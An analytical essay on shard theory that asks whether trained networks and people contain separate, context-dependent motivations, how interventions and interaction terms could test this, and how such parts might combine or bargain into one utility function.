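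A year after his comment, Pope said on AXRP that he thought it a mistake to describe people or AI models as having fixed goals. He preferred to describe them as having rules for moving from one goal to another, and compared this to a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a limited number of states. This is compatible with the continuous picture, despite the automaton's discrete states, because a system can switch sharply between goals even if the computations behind those goals have no borders. Pope's density claim is about components, so evidence of sharp switches wouldn't refute it.

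### What Pope concluded about values

Pope's comment uses the continuous picture to argue that a value has no "true" version. Someone who thinks of values as discrete may be alarmed if they reflect on fairness twice and reach different answers, because on that view at least one answer must have missed the real value. On the continuous picture, the answers are two samples from one distribution. Looking for the true version would be like looking for a "true" sample that captures a whole normal distribution in one number.

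The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a normal distribution still has a definite average and spread, and people can be mistaken about both. It replaces a single true version of fairness with a true distribution of versions, which an AI could still get wrong. The varying answers are also weak evidence for this view, since ten careful measurements of a table will differ slightly even though the table has one length.

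People also have to act on their values, and samples don't determine how. Suppose someone is dividing a cake, and half of their ideas of fairness cluster around equal shares and half around shares according to need. They might take the average, but in the two-bump example the average, 1.5, is the sparsest point between the peaks. The compromise could match hardly any of the person's ideas of fairness.

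Sometimes one version of a concept is the right one. Pope described on AXRP how language models can represent whether one sentence logically implies another, and also represent cruder stand-ins, such as how many words the two sentences share. A model trained further to judge implication may rely on a stand-in, getting every training example right but failing on new ones. The model contains several versions of the concept, which fits Pope's picture, but only one of them is about implication. Mapping where the computations are concentrated wouldn't show whether fairness also has a correct version, which is a question for moral philosophy.

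The continuous picture also made Pope more hopeful about AI alignment. He argued that if people and AIs each had a discrete set of true values, the two sets would have to match almost perfectly for an AI to pursue what people want, but two distributions can overlap significantly without being the same. In the interview, he similarly said that an AI need not reproduce anyone's particular values exactly, and that the most important thing was for it to want to keep being good. He wanted AIs to "come close enough so that they don't literally kill us all".

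Partial overlap doesn't depend on continuity, though. Two lists of ten separate values can have eight in common. The important question is how much harm the remaining difference does. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. In a standard example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, an AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one pleasant experience.

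The harm from leaving out one of a person's values depends on how those values combine. Suppose an AI that values only food has 100 units of resources to divide between food and company for someone who wants both. If the person's satisfaction is $\sqrt{\text{food}} + \sqrt{\text{company}}$, the best division is 50 units for each, which scores about 14.1. The AI spends everything on food, which scores 10, or about 71 percent of the best possible score. If satisfaction is instead $\sqrt{\text{food} \times \text{company}}$, the best division scores 50 and the AI's choice scores 0. The same omission therefore loses less than a third of the possible satisfaction under the first formula and all of it under the second, and the continuous view gives no reason to expect the first.

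*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* models training that happens only once, before deployment, as a guarantee that the AI's value function is similar to a human one. Overlap in Pope's sense does not provide that guarantee, because a value function scores outcomes, whereas Pope's distributions are over computations. An AI and a person could share most of their computations and still disagree sharply about outcomes that neither had met before.

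*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally against relying on small differences. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to track once someone optimizes it hard. The paper argues that training errors always leave some gap between the objective developers intend and the one a system learns. Without a mathematical description of that gap, nobody can tell whether it is harmless or will become disastrous under strong optimization. If that is right, an engineer who measured a 95 percent overlap with human values still wouldn't know whether it was enough.

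Pope gave an example of such a failure. Researchers had trained a classifier on only 200 positive and negative examples and used it to make a language model's text more cheerful. He thought that, of all possible text, whatever the classifier rated highest would probably be nonsense. He answered that human values aren't aimed at maximizing any internal score. That seems right, since most people would refuse brain surgery that left them convinced that all was well. But his optimism then rests partly on AIs not optimizing any one score very hard, which could be true whether their values were discrete or continuous.

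A partial overlap would also have to last. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* records a discussion of this between Turner and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. They were considering a thought experiment about building an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Turner argued that an agent that decides mainly by whether a plan leads to more diamonds would not adopt a new goal that produces none, since that plan leads to fewer diamonds. Soares pointed out that the problem was not to build an AI that makes "a little diamond", and Turner replied that he hadn't claimed to solve the maximization problem. Turner's argument is plausible for a motivation that dominates the agent's decisions. It is much weaker for human values that make up a small part of an AI's distribution, because the agent might then choose its new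 goals mostly on other grounds.

Pope's remaining inference is about ontologies, the kinds of thing that someone takes the world to contain. An ontological crisis occurs when someone comes to understand the world better and their new ontology no longer contains the things that a goal was about. Pope pointed out that people who learn quantum mechanics don't seem to go through one. He suggested that they hold a distribution over ontologies and that learning extends it into a new region. This happens gradually, so their existing values can usually adjust along the way.

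This fits the physics student, who still sees tables and friends while learning about wave functions. But a student with two separate ontologies, one used in the laboratory and the other at home, would do the same. Gradual learning describes how concepts appear during training, so it doesn't show that the components are continuous. Some cases are also harder than physics. If someone's main aim is to do God's will and they stop believing in God, the loss of faith may take years, but at the end the aim no longer has an object. They may come to care about kindness or loyalty to a community instead, and the old aim doesn't determine which.

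### Kulveit's agenty subparts

Jan Kulveit, a core member of the Prague group, replied that shards seemed to be basically what he had called "agenty subparts". He had described these in 2018 in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. His model relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and acts to make some of its predictions come true. In the model, a subsystem tracks a variable and predicts a desirable value for it, and the gap between the prediction and reality creates a need to act. The variable can be as simple as hunger or as complicated as social status, so the subsystems differ greatly in size.

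The problem of how finely to divide the mind arises here as well. In the post, Kulveit complains that psychologists tend to divide it into subpersonalities that are almost complete people, while the parts in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* are often about as simple as logic gates. Kulveit wanted something in between.

Kulveit called a subpart "agenty" when the intentional stance describes it well. Taking the intentional stance, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means predicting something's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Kulveit also used this test in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) to decide when a group of agents counts as an agent itself. He judged descriptions by a standard from information theory, under which a good description is short and leaves few errors to correct. For example, "it wants juice" might replace a long list of reactions to pouches, cups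 and fridges. Descriptions can be better or worse to any degree, so Kulveit concluded in his reply that the subparts would have fluid boundaries.

That conclusion agrees with Pope's, but the two ideas are less alike than Kulveit suggested. Pope's density depends on where a network's computations are concentrated, while Kulveit's test depends on which descriptions predict behavior well. A network could have a dense cluster of juice reflexes so rigid that attributing a desire to it would not improve predictions. It could also behave as if it wanted juice because of computations scattered across the space. Boundaries could still be sharp in practice even though Kulveit's test comes in degrees. If one way of dividing the network gave a far shorter description than any other, investigators would have good reason to treat its boundaries as real.

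Kulveit objected to treating shards in people as a failure of inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goals its training was meant to instill. He saw the subparts as a practical way for evolution to build preferences for valuable states into the brain, given how little information it could pass on. He also thought Pope might be underestimating how much evolution had reused older control systems. Animals sought to reproduce long before they had complex brains, so evolution only had to connect newer subparts to these systems, many of which respond to states of the body or chemicals in the blood. Pope later gave innate circuits much the same role when explaining the behavior of the salt-deprived rats.

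If Kulveit is right about this, some human motivations could have separate anchors even if the learned computations around them form a continuum. For example, hunger and thirst depend on partly different signals from the body, though their learned computations may overlap a lot. An artificial network has no such anchors unless its engineers provide them, so a clean division among human motivations wouldn't be strong evidence that trained networks divide the same way.

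## When a division into parts is justified

For an artificial network, the case for separate motivations has to rest on what reward does to the weights. Pope and Turner never set that case out step by step, but their story about juice and friends suggests an argument like this:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that ran shortly before it.
2. Rewards come in distinct kinds, such as sugar and a friend's smile.
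3. The credit for each kind of reward goes mainly to the computations that brought it about.
4. Those computations run again only in situations like the ones in which they gained strength.
5. So learning produces separate components, roughly one for each kind of reward.

Each premise is true to some extent, and each leaves room for the components to run together.

### From rewards to separate components

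Many computations run before any reward, and many of them have nothing to do with getting it. When the baby gets juice, credit may also reach computations for dealing with friends that happened to be active. Accidents like this matter less as rewards accumulate. Suppose each pouch of juice adds 0.1 to the strength of a computation that helps to get juice, and also randomly raises or lowers the strength of every computation by about 0.3. After $n$ pouches the steady gain is $0.1n$, but the random changes partly cancel, so their total is typically only about $0.3\sqrt{n}$. After nine pouches both are 0.9. After 900 pouches the gain is 90 and the random changes total about 9. So noisy credit should blur new motivations more than old ones. But accidents that recur every time don't cancel. If a grandmother hands over every pouch, the computations that recognize her keep gaining strength along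 with the ones that find juice.

Sugar and smiles may well be distinct kinds of reward in a brain, because different innate circuits respond to them. An artificial agent usually receives its reward as a single number, and the situations that earn it can differ by degrees. For example, a delivery robot that gets more reward for arriving early and for handling parcels gently is rewarded for every mixture of speed and care, so it has no obvious reason to develop one component for speed and another for care. Millidge thought shard theory assumes a reward function that covers many different kinds of objective. He considered this a fairly safe assumption about advanced AI because he thought animals learn in roughly that way. Training one model on mathematics, programming and conversation provides some of this variety, though the rewards within each subject can still vary by degrees.

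Credit can go mainly to the responsible computations only if different behaviors rely on largely different computations. Suppose a baby's score for reaching towards juice is the sum of ten weights, and so is its score for waving to a friend. The two sums share two weights, because both behaviors use the same circuit to lift the arm. A reward for reaching that adds 0.1 to each of its ten weights raises the reaching score by 1.0 and the waving score by 0.2. If the behaviors shared eight weights, the waving score would rise by 0.8, and juice would train the baby to wave almost as much as to reach. The learning rule doesn't favor either arrangement, because it changes each weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the action, whatever else the weight does.

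Computations can also activate in situations unlike the one in which they were first reinforced. According to CHAI's summary, credit assignment both strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to a reward. Udell's *Shard Theory* describes one way this could happen, in which computations that chain together come to respond to a wider range of inputs. Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* treats as a separate claim the idea that shards are inactive most of the time and run largely independently when active. Lang neither accepted nor rejected this claim, and thought that looking inside policy networks would be more useful than further speculation.

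Shared weights are stronger evidence against separate components than broad activation is. The heart beats all the time, yet it is a different organ from the lungs. A network could likewise have a component that checks every plan for danger, in every context, and shares little machinery with anything else. It would be a good example of a part, though not of a shard, because a shard has to depend on context.

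So the argument works best where the rewards differ in kind and the behaviors that earn them share little machinery. Whether a training process produces such behaviors is an empirical question, and the argument's account of where credit goes assumes an answer to it.

### Why learning might splinter

Millidge found it puzzling that behavior should split into separate parts, even after accepting that reward strengthens past behavior. He explains shards by first distinguishing two ways of choosing an action. A chess program can search through possible continuations each time it moves, which he calls direct inference. It can also rely on answers that training has stored in its weights, which he calls amortized inference. The simple learning rule described earlier produces stored answers, so Millidge thought of shards as cached behaviors.

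A network can store learned answers without dividing them into separate parts, though. Millidge's best guess was that shard theory makes the further empirical claim that networks tend to form loosely coupled subnetworks as they train, each of which carries out some behavior that reward has strengthened. He described two other ways a network could develop. It might be "one big circuit", in which every reward slightly adjusts everything and changes the probabilities of all actions. Or it might mainly classify the situation it is in and then produce the one action that fits. The parts of that network would be competing interpretations of the scene, which Millidge called "perceptual shards". A baby with such a network might see the room as a place to get juice or as a place to see a friend, and the two motivations would never compete over what to do.

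All three networks could behave identically. Millidge thought architecture might affect which one develops. In many current networks, including the transformers behind language models, each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. A circuit can then contribute to a decision without every later layer reprocessing its output, which might favor separate circuits whose outputs are added together. Writing in 2022, he found the evidence mixed and said he knew of almost no studies of the inner workings of large policy networks.

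Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) also gives a more general reason to expect parts. It argues that complex systems evolve much faster if they can build on stable intermediate forms, and compares problem solving to opening a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500. By analogy, a learner that could get better at obtaining juice without disturbing its friendships would learn much faster than one that had to get both right at once.

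The analogy is weaker for networks than for burglars or evolution. The standard training method calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the rewarded action more or less likely. It can do this whether or not the weights form groups, much as if a burglar heard a faint click from every dial at once. Separate parts are therefore less necessary for training than for blind search, although they may still help when improving one behavior would otherwise damage another.

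Parts could also disappear after forming. Lang suggested that an agent that plans well might unlearn its earlier rules of thumb once they became irrelevant or got in the way of reward. It might end up caring about only a few outcomes, so that a small change in any of them could greatly change its behavior. Similarly, Millidge didn't expect an ideal planner that works entirely by direct inference to form shards at all. If they are right, finding separate motivations halfway through training wouldn't establish that the finished system has them.

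### Lines that make no difference

Someone who wants to find parts in a network can always draw them. Pope's three-layer network illustrates this. In the simplest learning rule, a reward $R$ changes each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta R\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a|s)}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the fraction measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the log-probability of the chosen action. The formula is the same whether we call the network one agent or three, so every weight changes by the same amount.

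Pope pointed out that this holds for any division of the weights into non-overlapping groups. A network with only ten weights has 115,975 such divisions, including one that puts the odd-numbered weights in one "agent" and the even-numbered weights in another. So the fact that a network can be described as several agents is not evidence that it contains several motivations.

Specialization could make one division better than another. Pope considered an extreme case in which one layer manipulated people, another solved math problems and a third helped people. Credit assignment was perfect, so a reward for a task changed only the layer that handled it. Training can put values into a layer only by changing its weights, so Pope concluded that the helping layer wouldn't acquire values about math or manipulation.

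Specialization of this kind is measurable. An arbitrary third of the weights would receive roughly a third of the change from every type of reward. If 90 percent of the change from math rewards is in one layer, and 90 percent of the change from helping rewards is in another, the division between those layers reflects a real difference in training history. This doesn't establish that the layers do separate things, because signals for a math problem also pass through the helping layer. That layer might affect the answers even if math rewards had never changed it.

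### Strong links within, weak links between

Simon's essay gives a way to describe how separate a working system's parts are. He considered a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room soon reach the same temperature, but differences between rooms may take days to even out.

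Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. The following matrix gives the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles, per hour and per degree of difference:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cdot & 1 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 1 & \cdot & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & \cdot & 1 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 1 & \cdot \end{pmatrix}$$

The large entries form two blocks, one for each room, and the entries outside the blocks are small. Simon called a system with this structure nearly decomposable. If the cubicles start at 30 and 18 degrees in one room and at 16 and 8 in the other, after three hours the cubicles within each room differ by a few hundredths of a degree, while the rooms are still at about 23.3 and 12.7 degrees. After four days the rooms differ by about a quarter of a degree.

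Simon concluded that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and that the other parts affect it only in aggregate over long ones. To predict how one room will warm or cool over the next day, an observer needs the average temperature next door but not the temperature of each cubicle.

The same analysis works if the cubicles are instead computations for noticing juice, reaching for it, recognizing a friend and smiling. Each entry then gives the strength of the influence between two computations. If we group the juice computations together and the friend computations together, about 2 percent of the total influence crosses between the groups. If we instead group noticing juice with recognizing a friend, and reaching with smiling, 99 percent does. Both are legitimate partitions in Pope's sense, but only the grouping by juice and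 friend lets an investigator study one group and mostly ignore the other. If every entry were 0.34, the total influence would be the same, but two thirds of it would cross between the groups however we paired the computations, so we would have no reason to divide the system.

Near-decomposability is a matter of degree. Simon observed that the number of systems that qualify depends on how weak we require the interactions between parts to be. By any strict standard, nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of conceivable systems, though he thought they were common in nature.

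Small entries also add up. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 computations, and every computation has a link of strength 1 to ten others in its own group and a link of strength 0.01 to all 1,000 in the other group. Each group then has 10,000 strong links within it and a million weak links to the other group, so half of the total influence is between groups. Someone who examined the links one by one would find two clear groups, even though each group affects the other about as much as it affects itself.

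Weak links can also have large effects when they are nonlinear. In an introduction to a reprint of the essay, the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers called Simon's assumption "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. For example, a friend's frown might send only a faint signal to the juice computations, but if they were already close to a threshold, it could stop the baby from reaching. A matrix of average influences would not show this. Cilliers suggested thinking of complex systems as decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. That is of limited help unless someone specifies when each description holds, but he was right that small average influences don't guarantee independence in every situation.

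### Tests by intervention

It is easier to establish what influences what inside a network by changing parts of it than by only observing it. Under the philosopher Carl Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability, something counts as a component of the mechanism behind a behavior if it is part of the system, some change to it changes the behavior, and some change to the behavior changes it.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrated the mutual manipulability criterion with a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Critics had called the criterion incoherent because a sensory neuron's firing is part of the worm's response, so nobody can change the whole response as if it were a separate cause of the firing. Craver and his coauthors replied that experimenters change only the input, the touch, and record the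 neuron's firing between that input and the output, the backward movement.

The revised test combines three experiments. To test a juice-seeking circuit, an investigator would first silence it, present juice and see whether the agent fails to reach. The investigator would then activate the circuit with no juice in view and see whether the agent reaches anyway. Finally, the investigator would present juice to the intact agent and check that the circuit becomes active as the agent reaches. The artificial activity also has to resemble the natural activity in kind and strength. Overstimulating the worm's neuron can kill the neuron, something that brushing the worm with a hair cannot do, so the neuron's death would reveal nothing about how the worm responds to touch.

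Philosophers still disagree about the revised criterion. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini consider the criticism of the original criterion decisive and dispute the revised one as well. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the revised criterion avoids incoherence only by reducing the relation between part and whole to causal mediation, in which an input affects an output through something in between. This objection may not matter to an engineer, because knowing that juice affects reaching through a certain circuit is enough reason to investigate the circuit.

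The larger problem for shards is that the test covers one behavior at a time. The circuit that lifts the baby's arm could pass all three experiments for reaching and all three for waving. Passing shows that the circuit contributes to juice-seeking, but not whether juice-seeking has a component of its own. To find out whether it does, an investigator also has to check that silencing the juice circuit doesn't affect waving and that silencing the friend circuit doesn't affect reaching.

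An investigator must also decide what to silence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things researchers call features, including single neurons, directions in the activations, the components a sparse autoencoder finds, and the nodes of a circuit. Silencing a neuron may damage many motivations, whereas silencing a direction that runs across thousands of neurons may affect only one. The same network could therefore look undivided when investigators silence neurons and divided when they silence directions.

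### Removing two things at once

Removing components in pairs gives a more direct measure of independence. Suppose a trash-collecting robot loses 4 points of performance when an investigator removes component A, and 3 points when the investigator removes B instead. Writing $L$ for the loss, the interaction term is

$$I = L_{AB} - (L_A + L_B).$$

| Loss when both are gone | Interaction term | Likely reading |
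|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | A and B contribute separately |
| 5 | −2 | Their contributions overlap |
| 10 | +3 | Each partly makes up for the loss of the other |

A joint loss of 5 points makes sense if 2 of them depend on both components. For example, A might find the trash and B might grip it, with both steps needed to earn those 2 points. If A also earns 2 points without B, and B earns 1 without A, then removing A lowers the score by 4 and removing B lowers it by 3. Removing both lowers it by only 5, because the robot can't lose the shared 2 points twice.

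Redundant copies have the opposite effect. Craver and colleagues use the example of kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes over, and the concentration doesn't measurably change unless the body is under strain. Someone who removed organs one at a time might conclude that neither kidney matters. Likewise, if a network has two copies of a computation worth 10 points, removing either copy alone loses no points and removing both loses 10, so the interaction term is +10.

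If a component has three copies, removing two of them still has no visible effect. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 components have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million subsets in all. Finding no effect from removing a single component is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant.

The interaction term also depends on how the investigator measures performance. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the logit for picking up trash, and the only alternative has a logit of 0. The robot picks up the trash about 98 percent of the time with both components, 88 percent with one, and 50 percent with neither. Removing A, B or both lowers the logit by 2, 2 and 4, so there is no interaction on that scale. The percentage falls by about 10, 10 and 48 points, which gives an interaction term of about 28 points. The components' contributions add up in logits, but the softmax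 function makes each component look like a partial backup for the other. Logits are better for testing whether two components add up inside this robot, while percentages are better for predicting how often it will leave the trash on the floor.

An interaction term of zero, even on the right scale, doesn't show that a division is natural. If a hundred small computations each add a little to the score for reaching, any way of splitting them into two piles makes that term zero. The piles contribute independently, but the grouping is arbitrary. To count as parts, two groups should have little effect on each other, and they should also affect different behaviors or respond to different situations. Pope's odd and even weights might meet the first condition in a simple enough network, but they would almost certainly fail the second.

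### Patterns worth naming

A division can also be judged by how much it lets us leave out of a description. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. His example is six pictures, each with 900 black or white dots. A program made each one by printing the same row of alternating black and white squares and then adding some noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the squares and then listing the dots that don't fit may take fewer. With the most efficient code, the list of exceptions takes about 73 bits if 1 percent of the dots are wrong, 422 bits at 10 percent, and 730 at 25 percent. At 50 percent it takes all 900, so describing the squares doesn't make the description any shorter.

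Kulveit's test for "agenty subparts" in the previous section was a standard of this type. It can also apply to divisions that don't treat the parts as agents. Suppose a child's preference between juice and a friend depends on how thirsty and how lonely she is, with 20 levels of each. A complete table of her preferences has 400 entries. If thirst and loneliness contribute separately and additively, dividing the preference into these two parts reduces the table to 40 numbers, 20 for each part. If they interact differently at every combination, describing the preference still takes 400 numbers.

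An investigator can also use the shorter description to predict behavior that nobody has observed yet. After watching the child in 100 well-chosen situations, the investigator could predict what the child would do in the other 300. If those predictions were correct, the division would be better justified than one that only summarized the original observations, because a division with enough parts can fit almost any set of observations.

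As with Kulveit's test, though, a compact description of behavior doesn't have to correspond to compact machinery. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) accepts a similar conclusion about language, that a linguistic theory can describe a real pattern even if no hard-coded circuit in a brain or network corresponds to it. Such a description may be enough to predict what the child will do, but removing her taste for juice by removing a circuit requires the pattern to exist in the machinery too.

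Patterns can also exist in the training data. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) interprets training as a search for real patterns in data, since a trained model replaces a long list of examples with compact rules. If sugar and smiles form two clear patterns in a child's experience, a learner has a reason to represent both. It could do so with two components or one shared set of weights, so a clear division in the rewards doesn't by itself show that the network is divided.

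### Found or imposed

Suppose an investigator divides a network into twelve components, and the division passes every test. Few influences cross between components, the effect of removing one depends little on whether another has been removed, and the twelve-part description predicts new behavior accurately. A realist would conclude that the investigator has discovered the network's twelve parts, while a pragmatist would conclude that the description works well for the questions the investigator asked and that a different one might work better for others.

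Simon left open a similar question: whether we can understand the world because it has nearly separate parts, or whether it only seems to have them because we fail to notice whatever lacks them. He thought the explanation from evolution made the first answer at least half of the truth. Researchers studying a network are more likely to notice only separate parts, because they often start with tools that can only return a list of components. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends making assumptions about how a network divides into parts explicit, so that researchers can tell a real obstacle from an artifact of their explanatory scheme. It also describes causal abstraction, a framework in which high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network serve different explanatory goals.

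When two descriptions are both good, Dennett's standard favors the pragmatist. One investigator might describe a network with three parts and be wrong about 5 percent of its choices, while another uses twelve parts and is wrong about 1 percent. Both descriptions are much shorter than a complete list of the choices. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, and that there need not be a deeper fact that makes one of them right. Craver and his coauthors are more realist about mechanisms, but they too define a mechanism by what it does. They point out that there is a mechanism for the worm's backing up, but no mechanism of the worm as such. If the same is true of a trained network, investigators have to decide which behaviors to explain before they can count its parts.

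The realist can reply that some borders appear again and again. Suppose one team groups the weights by which rewards changed them, another removes components and measures the interactions, and a third looks for the shortest description of behavior. If all three find the same twelve groups, the pragmatist has to explain the agreement. *You Can't Fight in Here!* expresses doubt that interpretability research will give very clean answers about which algorithms in a network are "the real ones". That doubt seems reasonable for networks in which many behaviors use the same circuits.

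The two readings also differ on whether a division that is useful for one purpose should be expected to be useful for another. A developer might find a component that lets them cleanly reduce flattery, and wonder whether it will also help predict how the model handles someone's money. A realist has some reason to expect that it will, because a real part should keep its boundaries when the question changes, while a pragmatist would want to test it first.

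## How the parts would interact

Without a rule for how a network's parts combine, two investigators could agree on exactly which parts it has and still predict different behavior. Shard theory doesn't supply such a rule. Pope and Turner described competing shards as bidding for plans, and wrote that "Somehow, the plan has to be coherent". Chan pointed out in his critique that the theory doesn't specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard carries, or how the bids turn into an action.

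### Three rules for one choice

The choice between juice in one room and a friend in another shows how much the rule matters. Say the juice-shard adds 2 to the logit for going to the juice, the friend-shard adds 1 to the logit for going to the friend, and nothing else affects either logit. If the bids simply add up, the softmax function gives

$$P(\text{juice}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73.$$

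Alternatively, each shard might have its own policy, and the baby's policy might be an even mixture of the two, as if the baby tossed a coin to decide which shard to follow. The juice-shard alone would choose juice with probability 0.88, since its logits are 2 and 0. The friend-shard alone would choose juice with probability 0.27. The baby would therefore choose juice with probability 0.57, the average of the two.

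A third possibility is that the stronger shard takes complete control, which gives juice a probability of 0.88. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet has described lampreys, a group of parasitic fish, as making decisions in roughly this way, with different brain regions bidding for different behaviors and the strongest bid suppressing the rest.

The rules also treat compromises differently. Suppose the baby can carry the juice to the friend, and the juice-shard adds 1.5 to the logit for that action while the friend-shard adds 0.8.

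| Rule | Probability of juice, with no compromise available | Probability of the compromise, when available |
|---|---|---|
| Bids add up | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Even mixture of policies | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Stronger shard in control | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Neither shard ranks the compromise first, but it becomes the most likely choice when the bids are added together, because its total of 2.3 is higher than the 2 for juice alone. Juice stays ahead under the other two rules, though only narrowly under the mixture.

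The outcome also depends on how often the baby applies the rule. Pope and Turner expected training to eliminate the habit of turning towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back again. Suppose the baby is three steps from each room, its bids add up, and they don't change on the way. If it decides once, it arrives in three steps and gets the juice 73 percent of the time. If it decides again before every step, it takes about 5.9 steps on average and reaches the juice first 95 percent of the time, because repeated decisions amplify the advantage of the stronger pull. The extra time is a reason to expect learning to favor bids for whole plans over bids for single movements.

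### One preference or two

An observer who sees the baby choose juice 73 percent of the time can explain it with two shards whose bids add up. But a single preference of strength 1 for juice over company explains it equally well, because the softmax function depends only on the difference between the logits:

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.73.$$

Bids of 5 and 4 would also give 0.73, as would a juice-shard that adds 0.5 to juice and a fear of the friend's dog that subtracts 0.5 from company. We therefore can't tell from choices in a single context that there are two parts, let alone how strong each one is.

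Adding a third option only partly helps to distinguish two shards from an undivided network. If the baby can also stay put, with a logit of 0, the two shards give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These rule out a baby that slightly prefers juice and is indifferent between the other two options, but an undivided network that scores the three options 2, 1 and 0 would produce the same probabilities.

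The rule for combining bids is just as hard to identify. In a toy model by Chan, the agent follows one shard at a time, with probabilities given by the softmax of the shards' strengths. With strengths of 2 and 1, the baby would choose juice with probability 0.73, and it would take several thousand choices to distinguish that from 0.72. Observing the baby in more contexts would narrow the possibilities, but a single preference can also vary with context.

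### Bids to a planner

In Chan's description of the theory, shards mostly bid to a planner rather than vote on actions directly. If remembering the taste of juice at the right moment has led the planner to choose juice, reward will have strengthened that way of remembering. But if the juice-shard has never drawn the planner's attention to a pouch, it is no more likely to do that than anything else. A bid in this sense is a learned habit of thought, and it can suit a new situation badly even when the planner is clever.

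A world model lets such habits influence choices that are only indirectly related to them. If a young man's world model represents a salaried job as a source of money for lollipops, a lollipop-shard could make him more likely to choose law school.

If shards bid to a planner, the weaker pull can also win. Suppose the planner still scores juice 2 and company 1, but an active friend-shard takes up so much of the baby's attention that the baby thinks of the juice plan only half the time. The baby then chooses juice with probability about 0.37. Someone who saw only the choices would conclude that the baby preferred company, even though the planner would score juice higher whenever it considered both.

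### Shards that keep rivals inactive

Chan calls a shard agentic if it has a specific goal and pursues it strategically in every context. For example, a shard for staying healthy might lead someone to walk home by a route that avoids the candy store. The candy-shard then doesn't activate and gets no reward, while the health-shard grows a little stronger. Chan concludes that the less agentic shards would gradually lose influence.

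He illustrated this with the same toy model. If the logits of agentic shards keep rising and the others stay fixed, the probability of following the others falls towards zero. How quickly it falls depends on how learning works. Suppose the two shards start equal, and each healthy walk raises the health-shard's logit by one minus its current probability, as in the simple learning rule with a reward and step size of 1. The health-shard then gains less from each walk as its probability rises. The chance of following the candy-shard drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent after ten walks, but takes about a hundred walks to reach 1 percent.

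The candy-shard in this model hasn't weakened. After a hundred walks, the health-shard's logit is about 4.6 higher. If a candy store opened on the new route and the smell raised the candy-shard's logit by 5, the person would go for the candy about 60 percent of the time. Chan suggested that regularization, which includes methods that shrink weights during training, might remove circuits that have fallen out of use. Without something like that, a shard that has lost control may regain it in the right context.

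Chan was unsure whether an agent becoming more coherent would look like some shards taking control or like shards merging and reconciling. One commenter asked why shards would survive at all if the more agentic ones win. Another replied that planning, evaluation and action would all still consist of shards, so a more coherent agent would be made of the same material. That may be true, but it avoids the question by broadening the meaning of "shard". If even an ideally rational agent consists of shards, we can't learn much about how rational an agent is by finding shards in it.

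### Bargaining towards one utility function

In an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong contributor, Turner described how an agent could become coherent with less conflict between its shards. His example was an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. While the agent is at work, its dog-shard makes it daydream about dogs, so it gets fewer diamonds without spending any more time with dogs.

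Suppose this agent has an eight-hour day, and each hour of real work yields one carat of diamond. It spends six hours at work, one of them daydreaming, and two hours with dogs, so it ends the day with 5 carats and 2 hours with dogs. Without the daydreaming it could have 5.5 carats and 2.5 hours with dogs, which is better by both standards. Turner expected that shards with enough time and enough ability to modify the agent would settle on an algorithm that avoids such waste. He thought many shard-based minds would end up maximizing expected utility, meaning the average of a single utility function over the possible outcomes.

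Eliminating waste doesn't determine which utility function they would settle on. Every division of the eight hours without daydreams is efficient. If carats and hours with dogs count equally, all these divisions score 8. If carats count even slightly more, the best day has eight carats and no dogs. One standard answer, from the mathematician John Nash, is to maximize the product of what each side gains compared with having no agreement. Writing $c$ for carats and $d$ for hours with dogs, the agent would maximize

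$$(c-5)(d-2) \quad \text{with} \quad c+d=8,$$

which gives 5.5 carats and 2.5 hours. But if the daydreams were worse and left the agent with only 4 carats to begin with, the same rule would give 5 carats and 3 hours. The dog-shard gets more out of the bargain by having been more disruptive before it.

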